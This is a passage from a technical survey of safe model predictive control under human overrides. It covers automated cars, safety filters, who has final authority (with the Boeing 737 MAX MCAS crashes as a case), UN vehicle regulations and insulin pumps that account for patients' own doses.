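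$$g_{n|k+1}(x,u)\le g_{n|k}(x,u)\qquad\text{for all } n\ge k.$$

When the car updates its predictions, the predicted danger zone for a particular moment may shrink, but it must not spread to positions that were earlier predicted to be safe at that moment.

A cautious prediction can satisfy this assumption even if the pedestrian's path is uncertain. Suppose the zone predicted for each moment contains every place the pedestrian could reach by then. At the next step, the car sees the pedestrian somewhere inside the first zone. The places the pedestrian can reach from there all lie within the zones the car has already predicted.

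Every plan must also end with the car at a standstill after five seconds. In the tests, the car could brake at up to 5 m/s², so it could stop from its top speed of 15.3 m/s in slightly more than three seconds. The five-second horizon is therefore long enough for a full stop, unlike the platoon's 1.5-second horizon. Recursive feasibility follows from the usual shifting argument. After the first action, the rest of the old plan still avoids every danger zone because none has grown, and the controller can add one more step of standing still.

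Standing still must count as safe. Batkovic and colleagues assume that pedestrians do not walk into a stopped car, and note that a parked car is not at fault for a collision under the road code. They acknowledge that stopping in the middle of a crossroads or on a zebra crossing raises harder questions.

The prediction must also include people the sensors cannot see. In one simulation, a wall hid a pedestrian until about 1.5 seconds into the run. A controller that reacted only to visible people braked fully and still hit the pedestrian. The safe controller placed a virtual pedestrian behind the wall, slowed down in advance and let the real one cross. When nobody appeared, it slowed but did not need to stop.

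Batkovic and colleagues then tested the controller in a Volvo XC90 on a closed track. The car turned left across two pedestrian crossings, stopping for the first pedestrian and clearing the second crossing before the next pedestrian arrived. Each optimisation took at most 40 milliseconds, within the 50 available. The pedestrians were simulated, and the car could not detect real ones. The test therefore shows that the method runs fast enough, but not that real people stay inside the predicted zones. The prediction model assumes that pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings and walk at close to an expected speed, so it does not cover someone who runs across the road elsewhere.

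### When someone does the unexpected

Two papers from 2025 deal with danger zones that grow unexpectedly. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the collision constraint strict and relaxes comfort limits in a fixed order. In its simulation, a pedestrian is 1 m closer than predicted. Letting the braking build up more abruptly is not enough, so the controller also allows harder braking. About a second later it restores the normal braking limit, and the car stops in time.

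*Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (Prignoli, Quan and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to simulated motorway cut-ins based on recorded traffic. When another car cuts in, the controller first gives up its preferred following distance, then its comfortable braking limit. In a second scenario, where this is not enough, it changes lanes, steering more sharply than comfort would normally allow.

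This method holds a limited amount of extra braking in reserve. At 50 km/h, a car needs 27.6 m to stop at a comfortable 3.5 m/s² and 12.1 m at 8 m/s². If the car plans with the comfortable limit, it can still stop in time when the clear road ahead unexpectedly shortens by up to 15.5 m, but not when it shortens by more.

Both papers therefore limit how much a danger zone may grow from one step to the next. If a zone grows more than this, the algorithm reports a failure and exits, with no further fallback. Even when the growth is within the limit, the guarantee holds only if a plan with relaxed comfort limits exists. The proofs assume that it does, rather than deriving this from how much the zone grows.

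### Two plans that share a first action

A car that always drives for the worst case makes slow progress. *Contingency MPC* keeps a plan for an emergency while the car otherwise drives normally. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, compute two plans at every step. The nominal plan follows the desired path under expected conditions. The contingency plan only has to get through a specified emergency. The constraint that connects them is

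$$u^{\text{nom}}_0=u^{\text{c}}_0 .$$

The car carries out this shared action and then computes two new plans, so it never has to choose between them. If the emergency occurs, the car should already be able to handle it.

Alsterda and colleagues tested the method with a Volkswagen GTI on a snowy left-hand turn that might be icy. The smallest radius a car can turn on a flat road at speed $v$ is $v^2/(\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At the test speed of 5 m/s, this radius is 10.2 m on snow, with an assumed $\mu$ of 0.25, and 25.5 m on ice, with an assumed $\mu$ of 0.10. A car that follows the centre of the lane until it reaches the ice may therefore be unable to stay on the road.

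On snow, the contingency controller moved toward the outside of the turn and steered in early, although no ice appeared. On polished ice, ordinary MPC followed the centreline, lost grip and slid across the road boundary, while the contingency controller drifted only 20 cm past the edge. The contingency controller controlled only the steering, and a separate system set the speed. Alsterda and colleagues note that slowing down may have been the simplest solution.

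According to Batkovic and colleagues, contingency MPC does not guarantee recursive feasibility in traffic. One reason is that the contingency plan does not have to end in a terminal set. Alsterda and colleagues penalise a bad final position and heading, but there may be no safe action after the last planned step. The road edges are also soft constraints, so the optimisation can return a plan that leaves the road.

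Another problem is that the shifting argument fails if the road is snowy, because the plans assume different friction. The car arrives where the nominal plan predicted, but the remaining contingency actions were planned for a car that had just driven on ice, so they start from the wrong state. This doesn't happen when the plans differ only in what another person does, because the shared action takes the car to the same state in both.

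In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues use a backup plan that does give recursive feasibility. Their controller first makes an optimistic plan that accepts a small risk of collision. It applies the plan's first action only if a fail-safe plan exists from the resulting state. Otherwise, it tries to compute a fail-safe plan from the current state. If it can't find one, it continues with the safe sequence it stored earlier, which always ends with the car at a standstill.

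### What the law allows and what a car can do

Each of these guarantees depends on what the designer assumes other people will do. Leung and colleagues assume only that the other driver is limited by what their car can physically do. Brüdigam and colleagues assume that other drivers obey the traffic rules and cannot brake harder than the automated car.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model behind the distance formula for the car and the barrier, combines physical limits with rules about reasonable behaviour. It is meant to ensure that a car following the rules never causes an accident, although another car may still hit it. Pek, Althoff and colleagues call a similar guarantee "legal safety". Their method checks an intended path against every lawful action other road users could take and provides a fallback if the path fails.

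An automated car can drive less cautiously if its planner assumes that other drivers obey traffic law. Suppose the car needs two seconds to clear a crossing, and the planner's only assumption about crossing traffic is a maximum speed. At the legal limit of 50 km/h, a crossing car covers 27.8 m in that time. At 80 km/h, it covers 44.4 m. If the planner allows for 80 km/h but the traffic is moving at 50 km/h, the automated car must wait for a gap of 3.2 seconds instead of two. If 1,200 cars pass each hour at random intervals, the average wait roughly triples, from 0.8 to 2.5 seconds.

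The wider assumption restricts the automated car more where the view is poor. If a building hides the road beyond 40 m, the car can cross under the legal assumption whenever the visible stretch is empty. Under the wider assumption, a hidden car could arrive in 1.8 seconds, so the automated car can never cross from that position and has to creep forward until it can see further.

The legal assumption fails when someone speeds. A car 28 m away travelling at 60 km/h arrives in 1.7 seconds, while the automated car is still in its path. The British figures for platoon drivers' likely behaviour suggest that such speeding is common. The automated car's passengers can be hurt even if the other driver is at fault.

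Better measurements make the physical assumption less restrictive. If the sensors measure a car's speed as 50 km/h, and the planner assumes that the car accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², the car can travel at most 33.8 m in the next two seconds. This does not help with hidden cars, whose speed the sensors cannot measure.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn from each driver's behaviour which of the physically possible actions that driver seems likely to take. This set of likely actions starts as an estimate and expands whenever the driver accelerates, brakes or swerves outside it. The contingency plan must avoid every position the other car could reach with actions in the set, and it must end in a terminal set where a fallback such as controlled braking keeps the autonomous vehicle safe.

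With these additions, Yang and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for contingency planning, but only from one update of the learned set until one full horizon before the next. The controller cannot know when the next update will come. After each update, the proof needs a new feasible plan as its starting point, and a driver who suddenly does something new could leave the car without one. Starting with all physically possible actions in the set would prevent such surprises, but the car would lose the efficiency that the learning was meant to provide.

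Legal limits poorly describe what a human will do after overriding the controller. An operator may take over because the lawful path is blocked, and then cross a solid line or mount the kerb. The permitted override set should therefore be based on what the machine can physically do, unless another component enforces tighter limits.

### An operator who may take over at the next step

Contingency MPC can be adapted to overrides by having the contingency branch describe an operator who takes control at the next step and keeps it for at most $m$ steps. The controller still chooses the current action $u_0$, which both branches share. On the icy turn, the controller needed one sequence of actions that would keep the car on the road, but during an override, every sequence the operator might choose from the permitted override set $H$ has to be safe.

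The set $S_m$ from the first section expresses this condition: from any state in it, any $m$ permitted human actions keep the machine in the safe set $S$. The controller may therefore apply $u_0$ only if

$$f(x(k),u_0)\in S_m .$$

A feasible plan then exists when the operator hands back control, even if they do so early. The condition applies however little weight the objective gives to the override branch. The choice of weight matters for agents designed to accept shutdown.

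This condition alone does not give recursive feasibility. If nobody takes over, the controller must satisfy it again at the next step, and $S_m$ may contain states from which no action does. The designer needs a set $C$ inside $S_m$ in which the controller can remain:

$$\text{for every } x\in C \text{ there is a } u\in U \text{ such that } f(x,u)\in C .$$

The constraint on the first action then becomes

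$$f(x(k),u_0)\in C .$$

If the machine starts in $C$, the controller can always satisfy this constraint until someone takes over. An override of up to $m$ steps can safely begin at any time. When the person hands back control, the machine may be outside $C$, and the guarantee does not cover another override until the controller has returned the machine to $C$.

If overrides can last up to two seconds, $C$ contains the states in which the car is at least $d(2)$ from the barrier, where $d$ is given by the earlier formula. The controller therefore has to stop the car 9 m before the barrier.

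The barrier example needs only one contingency trajectory, because full acceleration for the whole two seconds is always the worst case. If the operator can also steer, the worst action depends on what is around the car, so the designer has to consider every action the operator could take. Forward reachability is no longer too pessimistic during the override, because the controller cannot react. The controller can react again after handback, so backward reachability is the right way to find $S$.

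Each added variable makes these calculations take much longer. On the grid that Leung and colleagues used, an eighth variable with nine possible values would multiply the number of points by nine. If the computing time grew in proportion, it would rise from 70 hours to about 26 days.

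## Safety filters that correct the human, and who has the last word

A safety filter allows a proposed action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one. If the filter sits between a driver and the car's engine, brakes and steering, the car stays within its limits however the driver behaves. Filtering also takes less computation than planning for every possible override, because the filter checks only the action the driver has just proposed.

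The drawback is that the driver can no longer overrule the machine. People often take over because they think the automation has made a mistake, and a filter that relies on the same sensors may repeat the mistake. Designers therefore have to choose whether the filter or the human acts last.

### How a predictive safety filter works

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a filter for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions along the way. Their *predictive safety filter* solves the MPC planning problem with a different objective. Given a proposed action $h$, it solves

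$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \|u_0-h\|$$

subject to the usual constraints, including that the plan must end in the terminal set. The objective contains nothing about fuel, comfort or progress. If some feasible plan begins with $h$, the smallest possible difference is zero and the machine carries out $h$. Otherwise it carries out the closest action that does begin a feasible plan.

Suppose the car is approaching a barrier at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s². The driver holds the accelerator at 3 m/s², and the filter checks this command ten times a second. With 40 m to go, the filter allows the command because the car could still stop after accelerating for another tenth of a second. With 35 m to go at the same speed, accelerating that long would leave too little room to stop, so the filter substitutes the closest safe action, which is to brake at about 1 m/s². This uses up the spare distance,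 so only full braking is safe at the next step. Within two steps, the car goes from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 6 m/s², although the driver has not moved the pedal.

The safety proof holds whether the proposed action $h$ comes from a learned policy, a human or a random number generator, because $h$ appears only in the objective. It affects which feasible plan the filter selects, but whether one exists depends on the state, the model and the constraints. Every action that reaches the machine is the first step of a feasible plan, so the usual shifting argument applies. Wabersich and Zeilinger mention human drivers and describe the filter as an assistance system that can "overrule the student driver".

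Their terminal set also has to meet a weaker condition than the standard one. The fallback must satisfy every constraint but need not keep the machine inside the terminal set. As a result, there may be no feasible plan of full length at some step. The filter then shortens the horizon by one step, and the rest of the previous plan is feasible for the shorter problem. If this happens $N$ times in a row, the machine has reached the terminal set and the fallback takes over.

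So far the model has been exact. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints a little more at each step of the plan to leave room to correct errors later. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the machine within its limits with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and a plan exists at the start. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5°. With their settings, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are 38% tighter than the real ones. The pendulum succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, and never broke a limit, whereas it did without the filter.

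### Two orders of authority

If the filter acts last, every human command passes through it before reaching the machine. If the human acts last, the filter corrects only the automation, and a human command goes straight to the machine. The two arrangements give different guarantees:

| | Filter acts last | Human acts last |
|---|---|---|
| What the human must do | Nothing, if every command passes through the filter | Stay within the permitted override set and any time limit |
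| During the override | All constraints hold | Constraints hold if the human meets these conditions |
| At handback | A feasible plan exists | A feasible plan exists if the human met these conditions |
| What can defeat the guarantee | A wrong model, sensor reading or constraint | A human who does something the designer ruled out |

If the safety filter acts after the human, the designer doesn't have to predict what the human will do. The car in front of the barrier doesn't need a 102.3 m reserve for a two-second override, because the filter prevents the driver from using up the braking distance.

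However, the filter enforces its constraints even when they don't fit the situation. Suppose a lorry is sliding toward the car and the only way out is over the kerb. If one constraint is to stay on the road, the filter steers the car back into the lorry's path. A human who can override the filter could escape, but could also drive over the kerb for no good reason.

### Filters for human drivers

*Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues) applies the idea to city traffic. The controller plans steering and acceleration about nine seconds ahead and penalises any difference from what the driver is doing now. It has no forecast of what the driver will do later, so the weight on this difference falls to a tenth after half a second. From then on, the controller mainly plans for smooth progress along the road. The whole plan must keep the car between the road's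 edges and the probability of a collision below a threshold.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the controller with a person using a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car through a left turn across traffic. The car never crashed in 50 random scenarios, although it received deliberately unsafe commands. In one run, an aggressive driver accelerated into the junction while other cars were passing. The controller stopped the car and let the driver merge once there was a large enough gap. It barely changed a calm driver's commands and didn't push that driver to set off when the junction was clear.

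Fifty runs without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 6%. Schwarting and colleagues call safety guaranteed because the constraints rule out likely collisions, but they do not require plans to end in a terminal set, so they have no proof of recursive feasibility. The long horizon makes this less of a problem than in the platoon. The controller also relies on outside forecasts of other cars and on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates in those forecasts.

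Nezami, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on Robust Model Predictive Control*, do prove recursive feasibility. They use MPC as a supervisor of whatever is steering the car, which may be learned software or a human. The supervisor works in three stages:

1. It predicts where the proposed steering would take the car by the next step, and looks for a feasible plan from there.
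2. If it finds one, the car carries out the proposed steering. The supervisor stores the beginning of the plan as a backup.
3. If it finds none, the car applies the backup stored one step earlier, with a correction for any disturbance since then. A second MPC controller then takes over.

The supervisor accepts or rejects each command without computing the nearest safe one, so a single unsafe command takes the steering away from the human. The proof allows for bounded disturbances, such as wind, but assumes a constant speed, 10 m/s in the example. The terminal set contains states in which the car drives close to one edge of the road. Because the supervisor cannot brake, the guarantee holds only if a strip along that edge is clear.

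A filter that waits until the last moment can also startle the driver, as the jump from acceleration to full braking suggests. A smoother alternative limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink. If $m(x)$ is the margin in state $x$, the filter allows only actions for which

$$m(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,m(x_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction between zero and one. The closer the machine comes to danger, the more slowly it may approach, so the corrections begin earlier and are gentler.

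*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of filter in a car-racing simulator with 83 people. Twenty-nine drove with the smooth filter, 29 with a last-moment filter and 25 with neither. The smooth filter nearly eliminated collisions and departures from the track. Its improvement over driving without a filter was significant, but its advantage over the last-moment filter was not.

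The smooth filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but its average change to the driver's commands was about 40% smaller. Participants felt more in control with it. Drivers seem to mind small, frequent corrections less than larger, less frequent ones.

This filter has no proof of safety, and Oh and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the absence of collisions. A neural network, trained on 12.8 million simulated steps, estimates the filter's safety margin. The training did not assume a worst-case opponent. A hostile opponent can always cause a crash by swerving sideways, so a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible.

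### Drivers who would not let go

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) found that who acted last depended partly on the driver's grip. Eleven people each shared the steering of a simulated vehicle with an MPC controller, avoiding obstacles at a constant 10 m/s. In each run of ten obstacles, two were invisible to the driver and two others to the automation.

The drivers shared control with the automation in three ways. With *button takeover*, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. With *automatic takeover*, the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision. With *haptic sharing*, the driver and a motor turned the same wheel throughout, and the driver could overpower the motor by gripping harder. The table gives the number of obstacles hit.

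| Scheme | Visible to both | Visible only to the automation | Visible only to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button takeover | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Automatic takeover | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic sharing | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

The 19 collisions happened when the automation tried to steer around an obstacle that the driver could not see. Drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel. The design gave the automation the last word, but the automation's motor had to turn a wheel that the driver was holding. A filter's guarantee requires every human command to pass through the filter, and here the driver's force on the wheel bypassed it. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect a very different result in a car with electronic steering, where the automation can turn the road wheels without turning the steering wheel.

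Button takeover, by contrast, was weaker when only the driver could see an obstacle. The vehicle began to swerve 8.3 m before the obstacle on average, compared with 11 m under automatic takeover, where the driver was already steering. Drivers needed time to realise that the automation had missed the obstacle and to press the button.

Haptic sharing had the fewest collisions overall, but the schemes differed significantly only on obstacles that the driver could not see. Sharing control also introduced new errors. When driving alone, neither the humans nor the automation hit an obstacle they could detect, but when sharing control they hit nine of the 594 that both could detect. The participants knew how many obstacles they and the automation would each miss. In a real car, such failures are rare and come without warning, so drivers may well react more slowly.

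Automation can also help a human carry out an override. *Predictive shared steering control for driver override in automated driving* describes an MPC controller that detects when a driver wants to change lanes and assists with the manoeuvre instead of resisting it. In a simulator test, drivers regained control easily and the transition was smooth.

### An override that may fail

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a takeover attempt that succeeds only with probability $p$, for instance because the interface is slow. The human and the automation both aim to minimise a shared cost. While the automation is in control, the human can try to take over alone, at a cost of $c_H$ for the effort and distraction. The two can also agree on a handover, which always succeeds but adds a cost of $c_A$ on the automation's side.

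Let $\Delta$ be the future cost that the team would save if the human were in control. An attempt to take over alone is better than doing nothing if $p\Delta\ge c_H$. It is better than an agreed handover if $(1-p)\Delta\le c_A$. A lone attempt is therefore the best choice only if

$$\frac{c_H}{p}\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ \frac{c_A}{1-p}.$$

No value of $\Delta$ can satisfy both conditions unless $p\ge c_H/(c_H+c_A)$. In the main example, $c_H=0.35$ and $c_A=0.2$, so the threshold is 0.636. Just above this threshold, the range of $\Delta$ that satisfies both conditions is still too narrow to contain any of the savings that arise in the simulation. Lone overrides become worthwhile at a success rate of about 0.68, and at 0.9 they are the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

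The threshold comes from costs that Banik and Hovakimyan chose, not from measurements of real operators. With equal costs it would be 0.5. In their second example, a car that has to stay in its lane, the same formula gives 0.667. They assume a success rate of 0.6 there, which is below the threshold, so the human should never try to take over alone. The best policy in that example has a worst-case cost only 1.2% lower than that of permanent human control.

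The model has no safety constraints and treats $p$ as known, but it still shows a weakness of unreliable overrides. Below the threshold, the human regains control only through an agreed handover, so the automation has to cooperate. In the model it always does, because both sides have the same information and aim. A real system with a faulty sensor may not offer a handover when the human needs one.

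### What the UN's vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways and similar roads. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes these rules, states in an introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time".

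The detailed rules are more qualified, and they differ between controls:

- **Steering:** The driver's input prevails once it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which is there to prevent accidental overrides.
- **Brake:** The driver's input prevails if it slows the car more than the system does, or if it holds the car at a standstill.
- **Accelerator:** The driver's input may override the system's speed control, but it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

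The system may reduce or suppress any of these inputs if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The human therefore has final control of steering and braking unless the filter intervenes in an emergency. This exception is optional, so a manufacturer can comply without building a filter that corrects the human.

The regulation also sets time limits for what follows a *transition demand*, the system's request for the driver to take over. The warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a stop in a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may not begin until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

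If the system can predict that it will have to stop driving, for example because the motorway ends, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point. The standstill has the same role here as a terminal set. At 60 km/h, ten seconds of driving followed by a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 200 m. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, it takes about 520 m. The system needs information about the road at least that far ahead, or it must slow down while it waits for the driver.

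A newer regulation goes beyond lane keeping. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but they are not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object to what it lists as draft Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

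The proposal covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the forum also amended around ninety existing regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including designs without traditional driver controls. The older principle that the driver's input prevails cannot apply to a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger could at most request a shutdown by asking the vehicle to stop, and the filter would always act last because the automation would still have to carry out the stop.

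### The Boeing 737 MAX

The main objection to giving a filter the last word is that it may be wrong when the human is right. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and showed how this can happen. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Like a safety filter, MCAS acted against the pilots' commands based on a sensor reading, although it was not a predictive safety filter and did no planning.

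Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, in 2019. One of the aircraft's two angle sensors read 21° too high, and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and MCAS kept pushing it back down. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but MCAS disabled that function. The aircraft's manuals did not mention MCAS.

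In a safety recommendation report the same year, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise unintended MCAS activation and respond correctly. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail's stabiliser, but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which competed for the pilots' attention.

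The pilots could overrule MCAS by using two switches to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not use them, although the crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. This kind of override helps only people who realise in time that they need it.

Even that was not enough in the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to Ethiopia's accident investigators, the crew used the switches but then could not turn the stabiliser's manual wheel at the speed the aircraft had reached. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override works only if the machine is still in a state from which the human can recover, which is the handback condition with the roles reversed.

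A predictive filter has the same vulnerability, because it plans from the measured state. If the measurement is wrong, a feasible plan from that state is no evidence that the real machine is safe. The filter may also block a harmless action because it finds no feasible plan for it. A car whose sensor reports a non-existent obstacle will brake hard on an open motorway, even if its driver is accelerating to get away from a lorry behind.

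### Better sensors, or a weaker filter

One reply is that a filter can make mistakes and still prevent more accidents than it causes. The racing study and the 19 collisions with obstacles that drivers could not see support this, since in both the automation was often right when the human was wrong. But the experimenters decided how often each side would fail in the obstacle study, and the racing simulator gave the filter accurate data. We therefore can't tell from either result how often a filter in a real car would be wrong when it disagreed with its driver.

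Designers can also make the filter less likely to act on false information. In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a revised MCAS that compares both angle sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by 5.5° or more, which gives the human the last word. This works for a single faulty sensor, but not if both fail in the same way or if the model itself is wrong.

Robust planning deals with smaller errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even minor deviations from the model can leave a predictive filter without a feasible plan. They add a second planning problem that permits constraint violations at a penalty, so it always has a solution. Its solutions steer the machine back toward states where the original filter has a feasible plan. This method helps a machine that has drifted slightly outside its limits, but it cannot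 detect that a sensor reading is off by 21°.

The remaining option is to limit how far the filter can depart from the human's command. The revised MCAS activates only once each time the sensors indicate too steep an angle, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column alone. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) applies a similar limit to a car driven remotely over a mobile network. The automation has final authority but may change the operator's steering only within a set range, which the design would show on the operator's screen. Both this limit and the collision constraint are soft, meaning the controller can violate them at a penalty, so if they conflict, the penalties determine which one it violates.

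A filter that can change the human's command only by a limited amount gives a weaker guarantee, and one that the human can always overpower cannot protect a human who persists in a mistake. Suppose the filter in the barrier car can change the driver's command by at most 5 m/s². If the driver keeps asking for 3 m/s² of acceleration, the filter can brake at only 2 m/s². The car then needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 33.3 m, so the filter has to step in much earlier. If the filter can change the command by only 3 m/s², the car never slows down, however early the filter steps in.

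## Insulin pumps that plan around the patient's own doses

A patient can override an insulin pump that plans with MPC by adding a dose within seconds, but that dose keeps acting for hours after the pump is back in control. Nearly all of the risk comes during those hours. This makes the override harder to handle than one in a car, where the driver's influence on the controls ends when the driver lets go.

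People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which can damage the heart, nerves and kidneys over the years, while too much can push glucose low enough to cause a coma. The usual goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and trials report the share of time a person spends there as *time in range*.

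### A dose decision every five minutes

An automated system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control algorithm. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (Sonzogni, Manzano and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical MPC version. Every five minutes, the controller predicts the next hour of glucose from recent readings, meals and insulin, then plans small background doses (*basal* insulin). The patient requests a larger dose, a *bolus*, for meals. A bolus overrides the controller's plan by adding insulin that the plan did not include.

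The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, uses model predictive control (MPC) to plan around the patient's own doses. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Meal Bolus* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018) tested the algorithm while the system was still in development. CamAPS FX, a phone app that grew out of research at the University of Cambridge, also uses MPC.

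Both the Omnipod 5 and the controller of Sonzogni and colleagues predict glucose 60 minutes ahead. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect after about 90 minutes and may act for up to eight hours. The 60-minute horizon is therefore too short, like the platoon's, because insulin that is still active can cause dangerously low glucose after the planned hour ends.

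### Insulin that nobody can take back

After an excessive dose, the controller can only withhold basal insulin that it would otherwise have delivered. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, describe its control action as one-sided, because a pump can add insulin but not remove it. Researchers have also tested pumps that deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but most pumps carry only insulin.

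*Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) reports that pumps that simply pause insulin delivery when they predict low glucose have drastically reduced the risk of lows at night. Pausing helps less if the patient already has a lot of insulin under the skin or in the blood.

The designer's choice of model determines whether the simulated body eventually recovers on its own. *Optimal Responses to Constrained Bolus Inputs to Models of T1D* (Townsend, 2022) compares two models. In the Bergman model, glucose always returns to a level set by the basal dose. The steady level in the Magdelaine model is unstable, so glucose does not return to it after a surplus dose. Townsend therefore has to limit the total bolus in the second model as well as its timing.

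### Counting the insulin already given

Designers compensate for the short horizon with an *insulin-on-board constraint*, which limits new insulin based on how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. Ellingsen, Dassau and colleagues introduced it into MPC in *Safety constraints in an artificial pancreatic beta cell* (2009). In their simulations, glucose fell too low in 50% of runs without the constraint and 10% with it.

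Sonzogni and colleagues use a simple version. If $b(k-i)$ is the bolus the patient received $i$ steps ago, the insulin on board is

$$\mathrm{IOB}(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{72}\left(1-\frac{i}{72}\right)b(k-i).$$

Seventy-two steps of five minutes make six hours. A 6-unit bolus counts as 6 units at first, 3 units after three hours and nothing after six. The controller may then choose a basal dose $u(k)$ of at most

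$$u_{\max}(k)=\begin{cases}u_{\lim}-\mathrm{IOB}(k) & \text{if } \mathrm{IOB}(k)<u_{\lim},\\ u_{\text{ref}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_{\lim}$ is 500 pmol and $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the patient's normal basal dose. The patient's own bolus thus tightens the limit on the pump from the next step on.

The formula's limit falls toward zero as active insulin approaches 500 pmol, then jumps back up to the normal basal dose (92 to 190 pmol for the patients in the study) once active insulin passes that level. After a large bolus, the constraint therefore stops the pump from adding extra insulin but does not make it withhold any. Whether the pump withholds insulin depends on the glucose prediction, which covers only an hour.

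Sonzogni and colleagues simulated eight virtual adults for three days, with and without the constraint. With it, all eight met the targets for low glucose, but average glucose across the group rose from 149 to 181 mg/dL, and they spent less than the recommended 70% of the time in range. Sonzogni and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line formula, which overestimates active insulin. The design's limits on glucose and insulin are soft, and its plan does not have to end in a terminal set, so it does not guarantee that glucose will stay within its limits after a bolus.

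*Clinical Evaluation of a Personalized Artificial Pancreas* (Dassau, Zisser and colleagues, 2013) tested MPC with Ellingsen's constraint in people. The analysis covered 18 sessions with 15 participants. Sessions lasted 6.3 hours on average, and most included a small meal not announced to the controller. Glucose was between 80 and 180 mg/dL 70% of the time, and no reference blood measurement fell below 70 mg/dL. The participants took no doses of their own during the sessions, so the trial tested the limit on the controller's insulin but not the controller's response to an override.

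The constraint also needs an accurate estimate of how long insulin acts. If the estimate is too short, the algorithm stops counting insulin that is still working and may give too much. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, cite evidence that absorption varies by 10–30% within the same person. They calculate a range for the amount of active insulin and choose a limit from it based on the patient's current glucose and the size of the model's prediction errors. In simulated adults, this raised time in the target glucose range from 83.8% to 92.7% and cut time with low glucose from 2.1% to zero.

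Commercial systems differ in which insulin they count as still active. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes societies, the Omnipod 5 counts meal doses, correction doses and the insulin its algorithm has delivered. The figure displayed by CamAPS FX includes only boluses the patient gave through its calculator. A patient who uses that figure to decide on another dose may have more active insulin than it shows.

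### The largest dose a pump can offset

A simplified example shows how large an override the controller can compensate for. The numbers are invented and are not dosing guidance.

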